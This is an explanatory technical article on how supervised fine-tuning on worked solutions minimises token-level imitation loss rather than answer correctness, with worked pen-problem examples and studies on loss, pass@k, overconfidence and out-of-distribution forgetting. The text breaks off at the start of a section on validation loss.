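# Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions: why token-level imitation does not target correctness

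## What does fine-tuning on worked solutions train a model to do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a language model that learned to continue ordinary text in pretraining and trains it further on prompts paired with good responses, written by a person or another model. For problems in mathematics, science or programming, the response is usually a worked solution, which goes through the steps and ends in a result. Developers who fine-tune on worked solutions generally want a model that gets more answers right, and they report its accuracy on test problems. But the training procedure minimises a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text of the solutions, one small unit at a time, and this measure includes no test of whether the answer is correct.

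### Origins and current use

A well-known early example is GSM8K, a dataset that OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). It contains 8,500 school mathematics problems with solutions in everyday language, split into 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. The team asked human writers to create the problems and explain their work as fully as they could in their own style. To catch mistakes, other workers solved every problem again, and the team repaired or discarded those on which the answers disagreed. A second round on a smaller subset still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems. An earlier dataset, AQuA-RAT (2017), is larger, with 100,000 problems, but Cobbe and colleagues considered it repetitive and poorly checked.

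Including the written steps in the training data makes a large difference to accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on full solutions, it solved 20.6% of the test problems, compared with 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to output only the final answer.

In 2026 SFT is usually one stage among several. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the standard sequence as SFT, then reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts according to a score, and finally on-policy distillation, which also uses the model's own outputs and pulls its predictions towards those of teacher models. Accounts of what SFT contributes differ a little. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the preceding generation, credits it with establishing "foundational capabilities" in each subject before reinforcement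 learning begins. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search, attributes the way the model responds to SFT and its gains in capability to reinforcement learning. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, writes that SFT teaches form. These accounts are summaries by people who build models, not experimental results.

SFT can also come after reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models. Three had SFT after reinforcement learning, two had SFT without reinforcement learning, and the smallest had no SFT. The scale of SFT has changed even more since GSM8K. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 330 billion tokens of SFT data, and two other language models wrote most of the example responses. The team did not filter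 the examples for correctness for the first 280 billion tokens, but kept only correct ones for the last 50 billion.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and the five larger *K2-Horizon* models have 250,624. Given some text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. To produce a response, software draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end.

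In a simple example problem, a shop sells 14 boxes of 12 pens, customers return 30 pens, and the task is to find how many pens stay sold. The training data contains this reference solution: "14 boxes of 12 pens make 168 pens. 168 − 30 = 138. The answer is 138." This solution has 20 tokens if every word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token and the end marker is left out. Real tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, may divide it differently, and some split 168 into three digits.

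Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability that it writes a particular solution is the product of the probabilities of that solution's tokens, each computed from everything before it. With x for the problem and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the solution y,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives each of the 20 tokens in the pen solution a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole text is then 0.9 to the power of 20, about 0.12, so roughly one attempt in eight would reproduce the reference word for word. The model may still answer correctly far more often, because many other texts also end in 138.

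### The training step

In SFT, the training code joins the problem and the reference solution into one sequence and feeds it to the model. The model computes next-token probabilities at every position in a single pass. For instance, after "168 − 30 =", it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including 138 and 148.

At each position in the solution, the code takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the reference token. The result is zero if that probability is one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The code adds up these values and calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights (its numerical parameters) would alter the total. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total. In practice, each update covers a batch of many examples, and a run may make several complete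 passes, called epochs, through the training set.

The model uses the problem statement to predict the solution, but the loss usually excludes the problem's tokens because the aim is to train the model to answer questions, not to write them. Engineers call this masking the prompt. *ZGCM-1*, a current example, uses masks in its training data to restrict the loss to the assistant's side of each conversation. Cobbe and colleagues, however, describe their basic fine-tuning loss as covering all training tokens. They mention masking the question for a second kind of model, which they trained to score solutions.

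Apart from the mask and the choice of text, this is close to pretraining. Cobbe and colleagues say they fine-tune with the same objective used to pretrain GPT-3, the family of models they started from.

Fine-tuning on worked solutions uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token of the solution from the reference's earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. Suppose the model, working alone, would usually calculate 14 times 12 as 158. During training, the loss penalizes this tendency once, at the token where the reference has 168. The model then predicts the next sentence from text containing 168, rather than the 158 it would probably have written. Teacher forcing makes training efficient because the model can process all positions at once without generating anything.

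When someone uses the model, it has no reference solution to follow, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If it writes 158, the subtraction starts from 158 and will probably give 128. Cobbe and colleagues saw this sensitivity to single mistakes as a central difficulty of mathematical reasoning, since a model that writes from left to right has no built-in way to correct an earlier error.

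### What the loss measures and what a user wants

The total that the training step lowers is the imitation loss, known in the technical literature as token-level cross-entropy:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the reference solution. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, give it in this form and point out what it amounts to. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so L equals −log p(y | x), with y the reference. To lower the loss is to make the reference solution, as a whole text, a more probable response to the problem. In the example with 20 tokens at 0.9 each, L is about 2.1. Many implementations divide the sum by the number of tokens and so work with an average. That changes the scale of the loss for a solution and leaves the balance among its tokens as it was.

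A user who asks about the pens cares about another number, the probability that a solution sampled from the model ends in a right answer:

Accuracy(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every solution y whose result is right

Besides the reference, this sum includes "12 × 14 = 168, minus 30 leaves 138" and a solution that treats the returned pens as two and a half boxes and multiplies the remaining 11.5 boxes by 12. It leaves out a text that copies the reference up to the last line of arithmetic and then gives 148. The loss L depends only on the probability of the reference. If the reference is correct, accuracy is at least that probability, which is 12% in the example. Accuracy can then be anywhere from 12% to 100%, depending on how the model spreads the remaining probability over right and wrong solutions, which L does not measure.

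Measuring accuracy requires a procedure that decides which answers are right, called a checker or verifier. For the pen problem, a few lines of code can find the number after "The answer is" and compare it with 138. Programming tasks usually come with tests that the model's code has to pass. Physics answers are harder to check because one correct formula can take many algebraic forms. Woodward and colleagues therefore ask the model to write its final formula as a short Python function. Their checker runs this function and a reference version, typically on five sets of inputs, and accepts the answer if the outputs differ by at most 0.000001.

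Accuracy in this field is usually called pass@1, the probability that one sampled solution passes the checker. Researchers estimate it by sampling because there are too many possible solutions to compute it exactly. For the main models they compared, Woodward and colleagues generated 100 solutions to each problem and based their estimates on the share that passed. Cobbe and colleagues used a similar measure, checking the single solution produced by choosing the most probable token at every step.

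The companion measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is right. For a single problem on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@10 of about 89% on that problem. The score on a test set is the average over its problems. A high pass@k means that the model can produce right solutions if someone samples enough of them and has a way to pick them out, but it is of little help to a person who asks only once.

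### Which tokens fix the result

Some of the 20 tokens in the pen solution affect the answer more than others. The first 168 is the result of the multiplication, and the 138 after the equals sign is the result of the subtraction. These are the decisive tokens, where a new number first appears in the text. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the choice begins at the first digit of each number. The minus sign also matters, because a plus sign would lead to 198.

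Most of the remaining tokens are copied numbers or wording. The model can copy 14, 12 and 30 from the problem statement, and the second 168 and the last 138 from earlier in the solution. A copying error would make the answer wrong, but copying takes no calculation. "Boxes of", "make" and "The answer is" could all be replaced with other phrases without changing the result. The imitation loss nevertheless has one equally weighted term for each of the 20 tokens.

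GSM8K provides an example of this equal treatment. Cobbe and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models often got the arithmetic wrong, so they annotated the solutions with each calculation in a fixed format. When a model wrote such an annotation at test time, a calculator supplied the number after the equals sign. Training gave these numbers no special status ("they are all just tokens", in the paper's words), even though they are the tokens that carry a new result.

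In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) found a much more uneven division in a set of questions and answers on housing law. The tokens of legal citations took up 81% of the weight in the loss, and the tokens that stated the answers took up 5%. They chose fields in which the required form of a document leaves little room for its content, and their examples teach facts rather than calculations, so the figures do not apply directly to mathematics. In the pen solution, the two decisive tokens make up 10% of the total.

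## Why can a wrong answer cost so little in the loss?

The imitation loss weights all tokens equally, but only a few of them determine the answer, so a model can get better at predicting a solution's text overall while getting worse at predicting its numbers. This is one thing people may mean when they say that SFT ignores correctness.

### Three separate claims

One claim is that SFT never scores the model's own answers. If the model gives 138 a probability of 0.40 after "168 − 30 =", the loss is 0.92 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), whether the remaining 0.60 is on 148, which is wrong, or on 140 as the start of "140 − 2 = 138", a clumsy route to the right answer. This would be true even if every reference in the training set were perfect.

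SFT also trains a model to imitate a wrong solution as strongly as a right one. The formula for the loss contains the problem and the reference text but no term for whether the text is correct. Suppose a training set contains the pen problem ten times, nine times with the answer 138 and once with 148. The total loss is lowest when the model gives 138 a probability of 0.9 and 148 a probability of 0.1, so a model that imitates the data perfectly makes the error as often as the demonstrators did. *VCORE* (2025), a paper on reweighting the loss, makes the similar point that a uniform average implicitly treats every single token as equally informative and reliable. Developers can avoid this problem by removing wrong solutions, although how much these solutions harm accuracy is an empirical question.

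A model can have a lower loss than another model and still be less likely to answer correctly. Flawless reference solutions do not prevent this, and neither does measuring the loss on problems that the models never saw in training.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why SFT on human-written summaries of Reddit posts fell short of what readers wanted. First, maximum likelihood, the principle behind the imitation loss, does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice among synonyms. Second, it encourages a model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. Third, quality can drop during sampling because the model then continues text unlike the text it trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024)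 also makes the first point, again using summaries as the example.

Stiennon and colleagues offered the sentence as a diagnosis and did not test its parts separately, but some of their data support it. Only 23% of the human-written references received the top overall score on a seven-point scale, so the demonstrations were not uniformly good. They also trained models on human judgements of whole summaries. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way over the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. But this training differs from SFT in all three respects, and its summaries were also longer, which accounted for about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. We therefore can't tell from this result how much the indifference to important errors contributed.

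### Two models and one decisive token

The less accurate of two models can have the lower loss. Suppose a reference solution has 100 tokens and only one is decisive. Any other token in that position makes the answer wrong, and the wording elsewhere does not affect the result. The chance of a right answer is then the probability the model assigns to the decisive token.

| Model | Probability of each of the 99 other tokens | Probability of the decisive token | Loss in nats | Chance of a right answer |
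| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10.54 | 90% |
| B | 0.91 | 0.40 | 10.25 | 40% |
| C | 0.942 | 0.01 | 10.52 | 1% |

Model B is slightly better than model A at predicting the wording and much worse at the calculation. B's loss is 0.81 nats higher than A's on the decisive token, but 0.011 nats lower on each of the other 99 tokens, which adds up to 1.09 nats. B therefore has the lower total loss, and would keep it until its chance of a right answer fell to about 30%.

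The loss correctly ranks model B as the better predictor of this text. Model A would reproduce the reference word for word about once in 38,000 attempts, and B about once in 28,000. But B's lower loss is not a sign that it solves the problem more often.

A published model can have a lower loss than another and still be less accurate. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) compared models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and by accuracy on a factual test built from Wikipedia. GPT-J-6B had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the much larger OPT-66B (7.4 against 7.6) but scored lower on the test (53.5% against 57.7%). These were pretrained models rather than models fine-tuned on worked solutions. Across all the models compared, the two measures were highly correlated, which suggests that such reversals were not the usual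 case.

The pen problem shows the reverse, a right solution with a high loss. A model that has adapted to the reference's style might usually give the expected token a probability of 0.9. Suppose a wrong solution follows the reference up to "168 − 30 =", then has 148 with a probability of 0.05, and repeats 148 at the end. Its loss is 5.0 nats. The right solution "12 × 14 = 168, minus 30 leaves 138." departs from the reference's style at the opening 12, the multiplication sign, the comma, "minus" and "leaves". If each of these also has a probability of 0.05 and the other six tokens have 0.9, its loss is 15.6 nats. Under these assumptions, the model is about 40,000 times as likely to write that particular wrong text as that particular right one. It may still be right most of the time by writing other solutions.

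The same thing can happen to a model that always solves the problem but words its solution differently from the reference. If the model nearly always starts with 12 and the reference starts with 14, it might give 14 a probability of only 0.02. That one token adds 3.9 nats to the loss, nearly twice what the entire 20-token reference would add if each token had a probability of 0.9.

### The same rule for every token

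The training step treats tokens alike because the slope of the loss has the same form at each of them. Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. For the loss at one position, −log p of the reference token, the derivative with respect to the logit of any token v is

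∂ℓ/∂z(v) = p(v) − 1 if v is the reference token, and p(v) otherwise

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* to explain why standard SFT treats every token equally. Training moves the logits against the gradient, so it raises the reference token's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The formula depends only on how probable each token already was.

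Suppose that after "168 − 30 =" the model gives 138 a probability of 0.6 and 148 a probability of 0.3, and that after "14 boxes of 12 pens" it gives "make" 0.6 and "hold" 0.3. In both cases, the slope is −0.4 for the token in the worked solution and 0.3 for the alternative, although "hold" is harmless and 148 makes the answer wrong. The same rule applies to the word "The" in "The answer is". Ruan and colleagues give a similar example of a harmless swap, "determine" in place of "calculate".

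For model B, the slope is −0.60 at the decisive token's logit and −0.09 at each of the 99 other reference tokens, which together add up to −8.91. The comparison is rough because each slope passes back to billions of shared weights, where the effects of different tokens can reinforce or cancel each other. Still, it gives an idea of how much of the training signal concerns wording, even when the model predicts the decisive token far worse than any other.

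The closing 138 in the pen solution adds very little to the loss. The text before it already contains "168 − 30 = 138", and the number after "The answer is" repeats that result. A model that copies reliably can give it a probability of 0.99 without being able to subtract. The loss on that token is then about 0.01 nats, and its slope with respect to the token's logit is −0.01. During training, teacher forcing always supplies the earlier 138 from the reference. In use, the model may well write 148 after the equals sign and then copy that number with equal confidence. A checker that reads the number after "The answer is" therefore grades a token from which the model learned almost nothing about subtraction.

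### The logarithm has no upper limit

A serious error does raise the loss, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, but small improvements on other tokens can offset the increase. If model A's probability for the decisive token fell from 0.90 to 0.01, the loss on that token would rise by 4.50 nats. Raising the probability of each of the 99 other tokens from 0.900 to 0.942 would cancel this increase, because it lowers the loss on each by 0.045 nats. Model C in the table has these probabilities. It is right once in a hundred attempts, yet its loss is marginally lower than A's. In a reference solution of 1,000 tokens with one decisive token, raising the others from 0.900 to about 0.904 would be enough.

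A model does not have to make this trade. One that gives 0.95 to all 100 tokens has a lower loss than any model in the table and is also more accurate. Training also pushes hardest where the prediction is worst, since the slope at a decisive token with a probability of 0.01 is about ten times the slope at one with 0.90. These points matter most for errors that a little training can fix. They matter less for a calculation that stays difficult for the model, because the loss can keep falling as the model gets better at predicting phrases and layout, while the calculation hardly improves.

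Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved an extreme version of this dilution in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model copies some string correctly and with certainty at every length, then for each sufficiently long version of that string there is another string that the model copies wrongly, and the average loss on these miscopied strings approaches zero as the length grows. The two strings can differ in a single bit. Changing one bit in a long input barely alters the model's outputs, so the model writes the original string, and the one wrong bit adds little to the average loss. The proof sets a minimum probability, as numerical software commonly does, so no single term in the loss can become infinite.

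The result applies to transformers, the standard architecture of language models, if their method of encoding position meets a condition that most current designs satisfy. It also assumes that the model always outputs the most probable token. To test the result, Veličković and colleagues compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one, using a small model trained only to copy and Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final one fell sharply, while the difference between the average losses on the two strings shrank. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its output.

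Veličković and colleagues also show that the training signal from the miscopied string vanishes. It vanishes because the loss is divided by the string's length. The slope at the wrong bit is close to its maximum size of 1, but averaging over a string of 10,000 bits divides it by 10,000. A loss that adds up the tokens without dividing would keep the signal, and the other tokens would outweigh it only if their small slopes added up to more.

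Because the loss has no upper limit, it can even rank a more accurate model below a less accurate one. On yes-or-no questions, each answer is one token, so dilution plays no part. If one model is right on 60% of them and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.6, its average loss is 0.67 nats. If a second model is right on 80% but always gives its choice 0.99, each error has a loss of 4.61 nats, and the average is 0.93. The second model's loss is higher because it is overconfident. Veličković and colleagues analyse the general case and find that when a model becomes more confident, it often has to become considerably more accurate as well, or its perplexity rises.

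They then looked for the effect in a model trained to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 bits, and they saved a copy of the model every 100 steps over a 5,000-step run. On new strings of the same lengths, copies with lower loss were almost always more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, copies with higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. The task is artificial, but the results suggest that loss is a much better guide to accuracy on problems like those in the training data than on unfamiliar ones.

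### How much of a real solution is routine?

The two-model example assumes one decisive token in a hundred. Ruan and colleagues measured a similar quantity in GSM8K solutions. They took a model's own correct solutions, replaced each token in turn with the model's second and third choices, and let the model finish the solution. They called a token critical if both replacements led to a wrong answer. Across five models, 6.7% to 11.6% of tokens were critical. Numbers made up more than 80% of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and more than half for Llama3.1-8B. Critical tokens are a somewhat broader category than decisive tokens because they can also include copied numbers.

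Critical tokens have about the same probability as other tokens. Qwen2.5-7B gave its critical tokens an average probability of 0.905 and the others 0.904. For Llama3.1-8B the averages were 0.525 and 0.532, and the largest difference among the three models examined was 0.697 against 0.631, for OLMo2-7B. Since a token's loss depends only on its probability, the size of the loss reveals very little about whether the answer depends on that token. However, these measurements cover only solutions the models wrote themselves. Reference solutions by other writers contain more improbable tokens, which are often a matter of style.

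Current reasoning models write far longer solutions than those in GSM8K, with false starts and checks. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) examined the loss on such traces token by token in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They collected about 500,000 math problems and had both DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solve each one. They kept only the traces that ended in the right answer, then fine-tuned four smaller models on DeepSeek's traces and gpt-oss's traces separately.

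After training on the DeepSeek traces, about 75% of tokens had a loss below 0.1 nats (a probability above 0.90), up from about 55% before training. Most of the remaining loss came from a minority of tokens. Among the 10% of tokens with the highest loss, the most frequent were words that steer the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in the DeepSeek traces and "Thus" and "yields" in the gpt-oss traces. Representative words of this kind had an average loss of 1.53 nats after training on the DeepSeek traces and 1.78 after training on the gpt-oss traces. The averages over all tokens differed much more in proportion, at 0.2 to 0.3 nats for DeepSeek and about 0.6 for gpt-oss.

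Li and colleagues call this a dilution effect. The DeepSeek traces contain a larger proportion of routine tokens, such as those in simple sums like "3 + 2 = 5", and these lower the average loss. If one token in six has a loss of 1.5 nats and the rest have none, the average is 0.25. If one in three has a loss of 1.8, the average is 0.6. A lower average can come almost entirely from the mix of tokens, with little difference in how well the model predicts the difficult ones.

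The models with the lower loss were also less accurate. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Llama3.1-8B reached 29.5% after training on the DeepSeek traces and 50.5% after training on the gpt-oss traces. The other three models also did worse with the DeepSeek traces, by about five percentage points. These losses can't be compared like those of models A and B, because each refers to a different set of texts. The high-loss tokens are also mostly connecting words, while simple calculations count as routine because the models already get them right. The measurement is good evidence that routine tokens can dominate an average loss, but it does not show that training made the models worse at the numbers in order to fit the wording. Li and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap to the reasoning style the smaller models learned, since the DeepSeek traces more often branch into new ideas without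 following them through. When the team removed the traces that branched most, average accuracy rose by up to 3.6 percentage points, even though every removed trace had ended in a right answer.

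## Do loss and accuracy come apart in real training runs?

Loss and accuracy do not always improve together in real training runs, and how they diverge depends on which loss and which accuracy a developer measures. Training loss is measured on the worked solutions the model is learning from. Held-out loss, also called test or validation loss, is measured on solutions the model never trained on, and developers often use it to decide when to stop training. Accuracy can mean pass@1 or pass@k, on problems like those in the training data or on different ones.

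### Longer training on GSM8K

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on the full GSM8K training set for 100 epochs. The loss on the test problems soon began to rise, but accuracy with one attempt per problem kept improving almost throughout. When the model had 100 attempts per problem, sampled with some randomness, the share of problems it solved at least once peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply.

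Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to overconfidence. As a model trains repeatedly on the same solutions, it assigns higher and higher probabilities to its predictions. Overconfidence also helps to explain the other two curves. It raises the test loss wherever an unseen reference differs from the wording to which the model assigns the highest probability, even if the answers are no worse. It doesn't affect a single attempt that always takes the most probable token, because 138 is the most probable at 0.6 just as it is at 0.99. But with 100 sampled attempts, an overconfident model writes nearly the same solution each time, so the extra attempts help little if that solution is wrong.

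The team needed varied solutions to train their second model, which scores solutions. They sampled these from a model trained for only two epochs, although its single-attempt accuracy was still improving at that point. Their ordinary fine-tuning results came from training for 20 epochs.

### Convincing style, missing facts

Accuracy can also fall while a model gets much better at imitating the style of its training data. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

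About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation model's answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal or better. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on the conversations lowered accuracy from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the larger one.

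The style measurements help to explain why the workers were impressed. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. A second sample from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of outputs with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. These measurements capture the kind of regularity that a model can use to lower its imitation loss, though they don't measure the loss itself. Every conversation in the training set shows how ChatGPT lays out an answer, while any particular fact may appear once or never.

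Part of the drop may come from format. Natural Questions accepts only an exact match, so a correct answer inside a chatty sentence can be marked wrong, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational training data and the benchmarks. When they trained the same models on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT in the style of the test, accuracy rose to 22% and 27%. Imitation can therefore raise factual accuracy if the examples resemble the test closely enough, and later projects that trained smaller models on long worked solutions have been much more successful. The result is strongest as a warning about evaluation, because the crowd workers mostly missed a weakness that a simple factual test exposed.

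### Overconfidence and repeated attempts

The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw with 100 attempts also occurs in a more recent model. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition math problems, and tested it on 500 others. In their main experiment, the model learned to give the answer without any working.

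| Epochs of training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

After the fourth epoch, 256 attempts per problem solved fewer than half of the problems. They would have solved practically all of them if the model had a 7.4% chance on every problem, so its successes were concentrated on a minority of problems. Routine wording can't be the cause here, because a bare answer contains almost none.

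Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with two problems and two hypothetical models. The first model always answers the first problem correctly and never the second. Its pass@1 is 50%, and more attempts don't raise its success rate. The second model gives each right answer a probability of only 0.1. Its pass@1 is 10%, but after 50 attempts at each problem it has almost certainly solved both. Its loss is also lower, at 2.3 nats per answer, while the first model's is infinite. Held-out loss and success over many attempts both get much worse when a right answer becomes very improbable. Pass@1 falls much less, which may be why it kept rising on GSM8K while the other two measures got worse.

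To check this explanation, the team measured the probability of the model's preferred answer to each test problem. This probability rose during training, and by the end only a small portion of the highly confident answers were correct. Easy problems contributed most to the damage. Early in the first epoch, a training step on unseen problems of any difficulty improved test results with 256 attempts per problem. Near the end of that epoch, a step on the easiest problems made those results worse.

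Their remedy, called direct coverage optimization, replaces the usual loss for an example with

ℓ = −log(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)

where p is the probability the model gives to the reference answer and k is the number of attempts the developer plans to make. The expression inside the logarithm is pass@k for that one problem, counting only the reference as right. The slope of this loss equals the slope of the ordinary loss multiplied by

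F = k p (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)

With k = 1, F is 1 and training is unchanged. With k = 256, F is about 0.58 when p is 1/256, 0.03 when p is 0.02, and practically zero when p is 0.1. Training thus stops reinforcing an answer once 256 attempts would probably find it, so the model doesn't keep growing more certain on its easiest problems. In the experiments, the best k for training was close to the number of attempts allowed in the test, and no single k was best for every number of attempts.

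The effect was much milder when the model trained on full worked solutions. Between the third and fifth epochs, pass@1 rose from 9.0% to 9.9% and pass@64 fell from 61.7% to 60.9%. The drop could easily be chance, given standard errors of 0.4 and 0.6 points. The sharp fall on GSM8K also involved worked solutions, but that run lasted 100 epochs.

Many different solutions lead to the same answer, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate p by sampling before they could apply their loss to worked solutions. After five epochs with k set to 64, their loss produced a pass@64 of 64.3%, compared with 60.9% under the ordinary loss, but a pass@1 of 7.8%, compared with 9.9%. The new loss increases variety but lowers single-attempt accuracy, so it makes sense only if the user has a checker to pick out the right attempt.

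Theorem proving meets that condition, because a proof assistant can check every proof. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write proofs in the Lean language and allowed about 4,000 attempts per theorem on the MiniF2F benchmark. The model proved 37.4% of the theorems when trained with the ordinary loss and 38.7% with the new loss. A version that limits confidence at each step of a proof reached 39.5% at its best setting. The gain was larger when they pooled the attempts of five models trained with different limits. Together, these models proved 43.6% of the theorems, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary model with the same total number of attempts.

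### When the rules of the problem change

Test loss and single-attempt accuracy can also rise together on out-of-distribution (OOD) problems, which differ from the training data. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) studied this in a card game in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. The model must combine the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. Each response first lists the numbers on the cards and then gives the formula. For the cards 1, 3, king and 6, (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) is a correct answer under the training rule, and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 is a correct answer under the test rule.

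The team saved numbered checkpoints of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-7B during SFT. The Llama model had learned the response format by checkpoint 50. From then to checkpoint 140, its loss and accuracy on problems with the new rule both rose. Qwen showed a similar discrepancy between loss and accuracy.

Jin and colleagues explain it by looking at the two steps of the response. The model increasingly followed the training rule, so it became less likely to convert a king to 13. At the same time, its arithmetic was improving, so when it got the numbers right, it was more likely to find a valid formula. The first change raised the loss by more than the second lowered it.

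Accuracy can still rise, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that on half of the problems, the probability of writing 13 falls from 0.10 to 0.001. The loss on each of these problems rises by 4.6 nats, but accuracy on them falls by at most 10 percentage points because the model was already failing nearly all of them. On the other half, suppose the model always gets the numbers right and the probability of the correct formula rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The loss on each of these falls by only 0.7 nats, while accuracy on them rises by 30 points.

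The explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading examples, and Jin and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the two steps. Many hands also have more than one valid formula, so correct answers that differ from the reference could account for some of the increase in loss.

After checkpoint 140, accuracy under the new rule declined while loss and accuracy under the training rule kept improving, so the ordinary test loss did not reveal the decline. The loss on new-rule problems did not identify the best checkpoint either, because it had been rising since checkpoint 50.

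### What reinforcement learning restored

Jin and colleagues next ran reinforcement learning from many of the saved checkpoints, with a reward for correct results. When it started from checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, the Llama model recovered some of the accuracy it had lost under the new rule, but it generally did no better than at its best point during SFT. They infer that reinforcement learning restores an ability that SFT first built and later damaged. They attribute the recovery to the reward, which counts every valid formula as correct, unlike the imitation loss.

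In a series of runs with Qwen, the recovery depended on the starting checkpoint. From checkpoint 800, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule from 14.1% to 19.7%, matching the highest figure for any SFT checkpoint in the series. From checkpoint 1,500, it lowered that accuracy from 14.1% to 7.7%, while accuracy under the training rule rose from 61.1% to 67.5%. The test had only 234 problems, so differences of two or three points mean little. Jin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs a balanced mix of right and wrong attempts, and that the model no longer produces this mix after too much SFT.

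They also tried a more realistic sequence, with SFT on the Open-R1 collection of worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They measured the average score on six benchmarks outside the training domain, including science questions and instruction following. For Qwen2.5-7B, this average fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT and recovered to 54.6 after reinforcement learning. For the 3-billion-parameter version, it fell from 46.4 to 42.0 and then rose to 43.6. In both cases the best checkpoint was the original model, so these runs show forgetting and partial recovery but not the early improvement seen in the card game.

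### Evidence in favour of validation loss

Validation loss predicted response quality much better in a large set of experiments on commercial tasks. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of the AI company Baseten fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data from four of the company's customer tasks, which they call security, leasing, support and docs. They tried many combinations of learning rate (the size of each weight update) and batch size, updating either all the weights or only a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA. For 224 fine-tuned models, they compared the loss on 200 held-out examples per task with GPT-5.5's scores for the quality of the models' own responses to the same prompts.

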